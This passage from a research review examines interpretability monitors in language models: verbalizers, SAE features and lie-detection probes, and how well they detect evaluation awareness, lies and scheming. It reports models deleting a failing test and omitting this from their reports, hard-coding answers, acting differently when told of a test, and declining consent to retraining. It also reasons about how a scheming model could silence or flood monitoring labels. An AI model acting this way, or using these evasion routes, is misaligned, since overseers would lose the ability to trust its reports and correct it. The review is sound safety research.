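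Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined what such readings measure, using Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if any of the 50 descriptions indicated it. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The readings generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, rose when they steered the model towards awareness, and fell when they steered it away.

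A verbalizer that only recognised test-like text would also give lower readings on more realistic prompts. Steering is a better check because the prompt stays the same, though adding a "testing" direction could make the verbalizer mention tests regardless of what the model believes. Two of 50 real coding transcripts also counted as aware, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the verbalizer was probably reporting their topic.

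Sampling can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measured rate of awareness was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test. If awareness shows up at one token in 200, a sample of 50 tokens will include such a token only 22% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the readings to compare conditions and warn against treating them as a measure of how strongly the model holds a belief.

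### When the tools disagree

Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview by comparing activations on prompts that described a situation as a test with activations on prompts that did not. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's findings. Anthropic is more confident about transcripts that both tools flagged, and presents four of them. In one, the model plays a consumer assistant that must work hidden advertising into its answers to cooking questions, and the verbalizer describes the conversation as an evaluation of the model's integrity.

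The four examples were among the top 5% of probe scores. If the verbalizer flagged 7.6% of 10,000 turns and the tools were unrelated, about 38 turns would still be both flagged and in that top 5% by chance. Four examples picked from a much larger set therefore can't show that the tools measure the same thing, and a weak correlation doesn't show which tool is wrong. The tools may also measure different things, since the probe's prompts stated openly that the situation was a test, while the verbalizer could respond to a vaguer suspicion.

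The verbalizer's descriptions and the SAE features differed more over grading. In one training episode, the model had to make failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, including worries about a penalty for the deletion. Anthropic found SAE features for self-aware rule-breaking, but none for awareness of a grader.

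Anthropic trusts the verbalizer in this case because the theme recurred at so many tokens, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. The SAE's size is a plausible explanation, since Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary also lacked features for many parts of the model's knowledge. But according to the task instructions, most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass. The verbalizer could have inferred a grader at many tokens from traces of that sentence. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent awareness influenced the model's behaviour.

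A model organism with a known hidden objective provides a fairer comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the Claude 3.5 Haiku organism, which exploits flaws in reward models. They trained a verbalizer and an SAE on general text that didn't include the synthetic documents about those flaws. Auditing agents with the verbalizer could find the hidden objective without access to the organism's training data. The SAE did not reliably help the agents. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

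The verbalizer had an advantage because it started as a copy of the organism, so its weights contained the secret. Some of its descriptions may have drawn on information in those weights instead of the activation. The choice of layer also mattered. Verbalizers trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the network often described individual habits but did not mention reward models.

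An SAE feature is a simple calculation on the activation and can't add made-up details, but an SAE can only detect concepts in its dictionary. A verbalizer can describe almost anything, including concepts the activation doesn't contain. Running it on every token of a large training run would also take far too much compute, so developers need a less compute-intensive tool to choose which passages to run it on.

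### What happened when Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, reducing the suspicion should change its behaviour. Anthropic tried this on an early version of Mythos Preview using three directions: awareness of being tested, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Researchers subtracted one direction at a time at every layer, using about the highest strength that didn't produce strange output. As a control, they used random pairs of sentences unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

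Suppressing any of the three directions made the model mention tests less often, as their names would suggest, and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with human misuse increased the most, while unprompted deception and cooperation with harmful operator instructions rose less. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even with steering. The control directions had smaller or nonsignificant effects. The steered model still misbehaved less often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

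The controls make it unlikely that general damage from steering explains the change. They don't show that the change came from whether the model believed it was being tested, because the control sentences about trains also don't mention danger or caution. If the directions for test awareness partly encode "this situation calls for care", suppressing them would make the model more willing to help with misuse whether or not it suspected a test. A direction for caution with no reference to testing would be a better control.

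### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

By June, Anthropic had changed how it screened training transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share weights, describes probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness. Anthropic ran these probes on every transcript for most of post-training. Previously, it had sampled transcripts and used SAE features. An AI investigator then examined the most concerning transcripts that the new screening found, mainly with a natural language autoencoder.

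The probes' names did not always match what they found. A "feeling bored" probe flagged a transcript in which the model copied from a reference solution and presented the result as ordinary engineering. In another case, the model calmly declined to consent to retraining and ruled out sabotage, while the verbalizer's descriptions of the same tokens referred to weighing sabotage. Anthropic warns against reading these descriptions as the model's real attitude, partly because the conversation was about the model's autonomy, and saw no corresponding sabotage in the model's behaviour. The investigator was instructed to look for conflicts between the activations and the stated reasoning, and because the verbalizer sometimes invents things, such a search will turn up some conflicts that don't exist.

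The card also reports awareness of graders in coding tasks, measured on another version of the model. Researchers ran the autoencoder on 50 random tokens per transcript, and a second judge, also given a summary of the task, classified any awareness as "nominal" (only noting that a grader exists) or "exploitative" (considering how to satisfy it). Both were more common in tasks that Anthropic had classified as easy to exploit, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only in those tasks. According to a summary of the card by the company Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of episodes in these high-risk tasks showed hidden awareness of a grader, and 6% were exploitative.

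This time Anthropic checked the readings with probes made from pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair said that the assistant's code would be graded. The probes supported the autoencoder's findings. Awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. In the high-risk tasks, Anthropic found evidence that awareness influenced some of the model's habits, mainly superficial communication habits, but saw no reason to think that awareness was seriously harming alignment.

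Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" for the 5.1 models, released in September, because of behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of evidence from activations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 reports evaluation awareness on a new scale. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

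The 43% and the 7.6% for Mythos Preview aren't comparable, because one is a share of transcripts, the other is a share of turns, and the criteria differ. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A high score means a judge thought the awareness affected a choice, but only an experiment can show what the model would have done without it.

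A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large, though peralice (2026) calls the tests very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when one added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment and no activations, so it doesn't test Anthropic's readings, but it does show that the newer model can behave quite differently when told about a test.

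### Whether the tools influence training

Anthropic states that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, or probe scores for Mythos 5. Neither model was therefore rewarded for keeping those activations or scores low, which is how Cundy and Gleave's models learned to evade a lie detector. For both models, however, Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed. It made no changes to training in direct response to the grader awareness it found in the version of Mythos 5 it studied.

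Correcting problems this way can still make a label less informative. Suppose 100 faulty training tasks reward cheating, a "reward hacking" label is active in 80 of them, and developers repair those 80. The label was inactive in the remaining 20, so the model will cheat less overall, but the cheating it still learns will mostly be of a kind that the label misses. Training favors such cheating much less strongly than in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, because a repaired task no longer rewards cheating. To measure the effect on the label, developers could keep a set of cheating episodes found by other means, such as checks on the submitted code, and record how many the label detects before and after each round of repairs.

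## Lie detectors tested on models whose beliefs were checked

Showing that a model lied is harder than showing that it cheated, which a developer can do by examining the code it submitted. A false statement is a lie only if the model believed something else when it made it, so reporting that a "deception" label missed a lie also means making a claim about the model's beliefs. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that existing test cases seldom provide enough evidence for such a claim.

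### When a false answer is not a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Simpler mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining leads to the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doubts it, it is probably not thinking about what the owner believes. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only to respond to the name that way, without trying to give Alice a false belief.

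Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. In one prompt from MASK, a public honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK counts this answer as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction without intending to deceive anyone.

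A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini usually kept that identity even after the researchers said it could stop role-playing. The same remark almost always ended the MASK roles, and it also ended the Qwen role when the prompt had told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda conclude that the prompt without "pretend" had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case Gemini was being honest when it falsely said it was Qwen.

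### Seven families of test models

Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of belief in seven families of open model organisms. The developers of three families, including AuditBench, had checked only behaviour. In three others, the evidence was better but could still reflect a learned pattern. For example, one model gives hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data, but it may have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

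The best evidence came from models trained to assume that the user is a man, or that the user is a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. In earlier tests, their answers generally fit the assumed gender when the user's gender was relevant but the prompt didn't ask about it. But in new tests by Cooney and colleagues, one of the models trained to assume the user is a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

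Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when describing itself. Without special training, it falsely confessed on four of 22 questions about its goals and training. The organism that Sheshadri and colleagues built from it said it had a secret objective to take over the world, but denied having a secret objective when asked separately. It was trained not to confess, which could explain the denial but not the invented objective.

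Cooney and colleagues also found label noise in a test called Harm Pressure. It counts an answer as a lie if the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly under harmless wordings but wrongly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. A second model checked the source questions and flagged 20% for a wrong answer key, 8% for ambiguity or several correct answers, and 2% for having no correct answer. In the Llama samples, this second model disputed the key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

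A wrong answer key doesn't make every such label wrong, because the model may believe the same wrong answer and then give a different one under pressure. But if all the disputed lie labels were wrong, a perfect detector would appear to miss a third of the lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda found another problem in an earlier version of the test. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so deliberately, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive.

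### Training a belief that can be tested

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours, such as assuming the user's gender and underperforming on maths questions in English. For each behaviour, they wrote instructions and had the original model answer about 2,000 questions while following them. Another model made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the corrected answers, without the instructions. The resulting organisms state the hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers.

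For the lie-detection tests, the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning showed the belief. The training data included such reasoning, so an organism could have been reciting it. The researchers therefore tested the gender and maths organisms on new tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. For example, the French translation of "I was very pleased" depends on the speaker's gender, so an organism that believes its user is a woman should write "contente".

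The gender organisms made the assumption they were trained to make in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6, compared with 49% for an earlier organism trained to assume a man. The comparison somewhat favours the new organisms, because an assumption counted if it appeared in either the answer or the written reasoning, and the earlier models wrote no reasoning. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

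### Accuracy on prompted lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors:

- **Apollo probe:** a probe trained on true and false facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive, which averages its scores over the answer.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** a probe that reads the activations where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie?"
- **Unrelated questions:** a classifier that asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other matters and uses the probabilities of the two replies, without reading activations.
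- **Judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and any written reasoning.

They first tested the detectors on 31 ordinary models, using prompts that instructed or pressured the models to lie about trivia. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) for five of the models. The capability index is a general ranking by the company Artificial Analysis.

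| Model | Capability index | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The trend is loose, since both probes did worse on Kimi K2.6 than on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 27B. The judge's trend probably also reflects whether models write out reasoning for it to read. The judge was close to chance on Llama 3.3 70B, which writes none.

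### Accuracy on trained lies

On the trained organisms, the detectors that had seemed most useful for models without readable reasoning lost much of their accuracy:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
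| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These figures are medians. The judge's balanced accuracy on the trained lies was 0.82. Cooney and colleagues trained the probes and the classifier from scratch on each organism, so the losses can't come from using an old detector on a changed model. But the training examples were prompted lies, which the organism may represent differently from the lies it learned during fine-tuning.

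Much of the Apollo probe's loss came from its threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. If its scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.75)}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.68$$

at the best threshold, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probe therefore still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold let most of them through.

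Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen 3.5 27B the gender instructions as a prompt to separate the effects of training and subject. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors may contribute to an audit but can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

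Better probes have since recovered much of the lost accuracy. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations in which the text itself shows whether the last answer is false. Their "axial" probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. They tested whether it could tell denials of goals an organism had from denials of goals it didn't have, using seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own. Its AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths organism.

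On these organisms, asking the model directly detected lies about as well as reading its activations. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe.

### Where written reasoning breaks down

The main evidence that these organisms were lying is their written reasoning. The judge has an unfair advantage because it reads the same reasoning that the researchers used to select the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a monitor had recognised from the reasoning, so their results may not apply to a model that lies without writing about it.

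Labelling answers this way would count a lie as honest whenever the model did not put its deception into words, so a detector that responded only to deception spelled out in words would get a perfect score. Cooney and colleagues describe the underlying circularity. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already be able to detect its lie in some setting, so the models they test on will tend to be those whose lies are easier to detect.

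The reasoning may also misstate what the model believes. In one denial, the maths organism wrote that it was trained to underperform in English and must not reveal this, yet the axial probe gave the denial a low score. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the organism did not necessarily believe it had the goal in that context. They support this with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Cooney and colleagues' figure of 94% doesn't establish whether the organism believed it here, because the figure comes from conversations in which the organism was solving maths problems, while here someone was asking about its behaviour.

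When Hollinsworth and colleagues added to the conversation an example of the organism underperforming, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, so the probe can work on this organism. But the example also made the denial contradict the visible conversation, which is the kind of lie the probe had been trained on, so the rise doesn't prove that the organism lacked the belief before.

Researchers can sometimes check a model's belief without relying on its reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions and kept those that a model answered the same way all ten times. They then told the model that the answer key marked a different option. If the model argued for that option, they counted the answer as a lie. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe separated these lies from honest answers almost perfectly. This check suits facts better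 than hidden goals, because a model trained to hide a goal may also deny it under neutral questioning.

### Words, falsehood and intent

Even with correct labels, a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing deception probes on text written with no intent to deceive. The model was sarcastic, played a game in which every answer had to be wrong, spoke as a medieval peasant, or recited or translated someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged these answers as deceptive.

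The sarcastic answers and the game contain statements that the model presumably knows are false, so a probe that detects known falsehoods would flag them too. Translation is a better test of whether a probe depends on the words, because the model is accurately translating someone else's claim. In either case, a high score from these probes isn't good evidence of intent to deceive.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion from about 2,000 probes. It finds that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions detect deceptive intent rather than particular content, although it suggests that a single probe is unlikely to detect every kind of deception. But a probe that works on many subjects could instead be detecting an instruction to lie. One of the probes Gupta and colleagues tested was trained on similar instruction pairs.

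Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model organism provides a stricter control for wording. It steers business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users on a free plan, so the same denial is a lie only when made to a business customer. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the axial probe flagged 94% of the lies and 2% of the matching denials to free users, a difference that wording can't explain. Some trace of the goal may remain on the free plan, where the AUROC was still 0.75.

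Researchers could run the same test on a feature labelled "strategic manipulation", using identically worded denials, some of them lies and some true. If the feature is active only on the lies, it is tracking something closer to lying, though not the motive for the lie.

### Telling three explanations apart

Suppose that a model organism denies having a hidden goal, and a "deception" feature is active on a share $r$ of the denials. This share depends on three unknowns:

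$$r = q\,t + (1-q)\,f$$

Here $q$ is the share of denials that are lies, $t$ is the share of lies on which the feature is active, and $f$ is the share of honest denials on which it is active. If every denial is a lie and the feature responds to only 20% of lies, $r$ is 20%. If only 20% of the denials are lies, and the feature responds to 80% of lies and 5% of honest denials, the result is the same:

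$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.20$$

A developer who sees 20% after a round of training can't tell whether training obfuscated the label, the label was poor from the start, or the model was mostly honest. Further measurements would separate these hypothetical cases:

| Measurement | Obfuscated label | Poor label | Mostly honest model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Denials on which the label is active | 20% | 20% | 20% |
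| Denials that a belief check confirms as lies | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Confirmed lies on which the label was active before training | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Confirmed lies on which the label is active now | 20% | 20% | 80% |

To check the belief, the developer could copy each conversation up to the question about the goal and replace that question with a task whose answer depends on the goal, as the French translation depends on gender. This tests the belief in nearly the same context as the denial. The result identifies the mostly honest model, and the label's earlier record on confirmed lies distinguishes the other two cases.

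If the label seems obfuscated, the developer should also run the old lies through the new model. If the label still responds to 80% of them, that suggests the model now words its lies differently, as Cundy and Gleave's models did. If the label misses the old lies too, the activations have changed, and a refitted probe can show whether the lies are still detectable in them.

An unreliable belief check can lead a developer to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the developer judged beliefs from written reasoning, and the mostly honest model wrote about its secret before every denial, as the maths organism did in the example above. The check would then count every denial as a lie. The label would seem to have fallen from 80% to 20%, and the developer would report obfuscation even though the label still worked.

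## Whether a scheming model could make intention labels misleading

A developer who reports obfuscation that never happened wastes some effort. Trusting a label that has become misleading is worse, because the developer may then deploy a scheming model, one that behaves well under oversight so it can pursue a hidden goal later.

A scheming model might make an intention label misleading in two ways. It might keep a label such as "strategic manipulation" from activating while it acts on its goal, or make the label activate so often on innocent text that people stop investigating it. Both possibilities assume that the label once worked, which may never have been true of the deception labels that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested. Researchers have shown that training can make activation monitors miss a behaviour that continues, but they knew which behaviour to look for. Nobody knows this when the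 goal is hidden, so much of the case for and against these possibilities rests on argument rather than experiment.

### What a quiet label is worth

Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that a model is scheming in a given case. The table shows this probability after a Bayes' theorem update for each of three invented labels, as in the earlier example of a deception feature that was inactive on 90% of lies.

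| Label | Quiet in scheming cases | Quiet in innocent cases | Probability of scheming if quiet | Probability of scheming if it fires |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Working | 20% | 95% | 2% | 64% |
| Silenced | 90% | 95% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Flooded | 20% | 50% | 4% | 15% |

The silenced label has the same figures as that feature, so its silence is almost worthless as evidence. A developer who doesn't know about the change will still read that silence as 2%. The flooded label instead raises many more false alarms. In 1,000 cases, the working label fires 125 times, and 80 of those alarms are real. The flooded label fires 530 times, but still only 80 of the alarms are real.

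Even a suspicion of silencing makes a difference. If the developer sees a 30% chance that the label no longer works on scheming cases, the probability of silence in such a case is

$$0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.41$$

and a quiet label lowers the probability of scheming only to 4.6%, twice the figure for a label known to work. An active label still raises it to 57%. Doubts about silencing therefore weaken reassurance much more than they weaken an alarm.

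### Three ways a label could fail

Training may reward a model for keeping intention labels inactive even if the model does not intend to do so. This can happen only if the labels' readings affect which behaviour training reinforces, and if misbehaviour that leaves the labels inactive is easier for training to reach than good behaviour. Both conditions held in the runs where Cundy and Gleave's models learned to lie without triggering a detector.

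The pressure on the activations themselves depends on how developers connect the detector to training. If they add its score to the loss, as Wehner and Fritz did, each update moves the activations directly towards values that the detector misses. Standard reinforcement learning works differently, as *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a literature review from the research group Aether, explains. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the update follows

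$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(y) - \lambda\, p(y))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $p$ is the detector's score, $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives this answer. The score only scales how strongly the update favours an answer. Direct pressure on the activations would need a further term, $-\lambda \nabla_\theta\, p(y)$, for how a change in the weights alters the score of the same answer, and these methods leave it out.

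Training can still indirectly push the model to evade the detector. In a correction to *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Steven Byrnes (2026) explains that if the model happens to form a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the detector, reinforcement learning will make the model repeat it.

Keeping the detector out of the reward may not be enough either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can make a model's written reasoning look safe, partly because a model trained to write safe-looking answers may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. The result concerns text, but something similar could happen to activations.

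A change of this kind could also be too narrow for general tests to detect. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a grader penalizes a model only when its reasoning mentions misaligned goals. The model learns to stop mentioning them, while the rest of its reasoning and its overall monitorability score stay the same. The grader sees 1.5% of training episodes, and the problem arises in 0.1% of those, or 15 episodes in a million (the review gives a figure ten times too high). OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they thought this case unlikely but could not share their reasons. Similarly, a developer who tested a hundred feature labels after training might find 99 intact, even though the one that failed was the only one that mattered.

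A second possibility is that the model shifts its activations at run time, without changing its weights. To hide a concept this way, it would need to know or guess which concept a monitor detects, then weaken that concept's trace while still using the concept. In the experiments on activation control, models could strengthen a named concept but had almost no effect on a score whose meaning they had to work out. A model with these abilities would be closer to triggering a label too often than to suppressing it. However, it would have to trigger the label in innocent conversations, and developers could investigate the sudden rise in alarms.

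Finally, a model could influence its own training, or it could influence the labels, since language models write most of them. It would need a role in that work, and it would have to act consistently enough across many separate runs to get past people's checks.

### Behaviour needs information

The main objection to the silencing version is that a model can't act on information it doesn't have. Suppose a model sabotages some tasks and does others properly. Something in its activations has to differ between the two kinds of task, or its answers could not depend on the difference. Let $G$ be whether the model treats a task as an opportunity, $H$ all the activations from which it computes its answer, and $B$ the answer. Since $G$ can affect $B$ only through $H$,

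$$I(G; B) \le I(G; H)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, in bits. The activations therefore reveal at least as much about the opportunity as the behaviour does. If one label goes quiet, a new probe could in principle find the information elsewhere. Byrnes accepts this part of the argument. If training taught a model to evade a tool, he writes, an accurate model of the situation would still exist inside it, but the tool would not show it.

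*The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* describes an experiment that supports the objection and also shows its main weakness. A model had to write code and could see the test for it, so it could pass by hard-coding the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no penalty from any probe, taught the model to hard-code answers. The AUROC of general deception probes on these answers fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, and fitting the probes after the reinforcement learning did not prevent the drop. However, a new probe trained on examples from the coding task scored 1.00.

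The information was still there, but finding it took labelled examples of the behaviour. The researchers could get those because the code shows whether an answer is hard-coded. The share of the model's responses that endorsed hard-coding also rose, from 10–40% to 45–65%. The model may no longer have treated hard-coding as dishonest. If so, a "deception" label that stayed inactive would have been accurate about the model's attitude but useless for catching the cheating.

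Hidden intentions are harder to check. If a model acts on its goal in one of every 10,000 transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 500,000 to collect 50 examples, and recognise each one. Model organisms can supply examples of planted goals, but Cooney and colleagues found that probes trained on prompted lies lost much of their accuracy on lies that a model had learned in training. A probe trained on a planted goal may transfer just as badly to a goal that arose unintentionally.

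The inequality also guarantees very little when the behaviour is rare. If a model exploits one task in a thousand, its answer can carry at most about 0.011 bits per task about whether it saw an opportunity, so the inequality can't guarantee more than that in the activations. It also doesn't guarantee that a simple probe can read the information, or that the information is in the layer where the SAE was trained. Probes learn from differences between examples, so they can't learn to detect a goal that the model always has. The model's recognition of an opportunity does vary, but a probe for that might detect only that nobody is checking the work, which is true of many harmless tasks.

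A commenter on Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) proposed a way to avoid searching for the intention. If people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that existing explanations cover only tiny parts of models and account for perhaps 20% to 50% of those parts. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that the idea might help if it were feasible, but doubted that current methods provide the required kind of understanding. An SAE's reconstruction can carry unexplained information in the exact strengths of its features, and some features may not "quite mean what we think". Leaving out the unexplained part of a model would not remove a goal encoded in features with innocent-sounding labels.

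In his post, Nanda argues more broadly against expecting very high reliability from interpretability. He used to think interpretability could realistically provide it, because a deceptive model can fake its answers more easily than its internal processing. He now thinks that judging methods by how easily a model can fool them is too lenient towards interpretability, which has serious problems even if models can't obfuscate their thoughts. It seems incredibly hard to him to prove that a model has no mechanism for deception, because researchers could always have missed it. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several safeguards, because a flawed signal is useful if its errors differ from those of the other safeguards.

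### Secrecy, the cost of hiding and agreement between tools

Developers might keep their detectors secret so that a model can't know what to avoid. This would make it harder for the model to control its activations at run time, but the model would still know about monitoring in general. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that models know they are language models and that someone is probably reading their reasoning. They could know this without knowing which direction in the activations a monitor reads.

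Keeping a detector secret gives no protection if its scores leak into training, because training can then select behaviour that doesn't trigger the detector, whether or not the model knows about it. Such leaks are hard to prevent. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes technical errors that exposed models' written reasoning to the training signal. One error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time, and an earlier one affected a small number of Opus 4.6 episodes. These errors involved text, but a developer trying to keep a feature label out of training must rely on the same kind of process. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the label's accuracy.

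Training may also favour good behaviour over hiding, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, tends to find the easiest change that raises the reward. Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that if the model can also earn the reward by behaving well, a safeguard only has to be harder to break than good behaviour is to learn. The Aether review reports coding experiments that fit this argument. Researchers penalised models both for triggering a probe and for moving away from the original model. When both penalties were high enough, all four models they studied learned honest solutions, which passed the tests as often as solutions from models with no incentive to cheat.

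This argument depends on the model being able to earn the reward honestly. When training rewarded the behaviour that a probe detected, models learned to evade the probe. A scheming model is in a similar position, because behaving honestly means giving up its goal. It may also need to hide only during the few tasks where it acts on that goal, so even a way of hiding that badly hurts performance on those tasks could have little effect on its average performance. The performance loss would protect developers best against a goal that needs long, complicated work, since the model would then have to suppress the label at every step.

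Agreement between different tools seems to offer stronger reassurance, because a scheming model would have to evade all of them. If an SAE feature, a probe and an activation verbalizer were independent and each had the working label's figures, the probability of scheming would fall from 10% to about 0.1% when none of them detects it.

But tools can fail together. Suppose that in 10% of scheming cases something defeats all of them at once, while their other failures are independent, so that each tool still misses 20% overall. The probability that all $n$ tools stay quiet in a scheming case is then

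$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^n$$

which is 0.111 for two tools and 0.101 for three. Silence from two tools lowers the probability of scheming to about 1.3%, and adding a third barely changes it. Further tools can't get around the shared failure.

Goodfire acknowledges in a footnote to *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) that the most successful interpretability tools so far, SAEs and similar dictionaries, rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts. A model that represented an intention in some other way could escape all of them. Goodfire expects more from tools that can express more complicated relations, such as activation oracles. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* distinguishes tools that already share blind spots from tools that degrade together when training targets one of them. A developer could measure shared blind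 spots on known misbehaviour, but joint degradation shows up only if someone trains against one tool and then tests the others. The weak agreement between the probe and the verbalizer in Claude Mythos Preview doesn't settle whether their errors are independent.

### The dispute over training with interpretability signals

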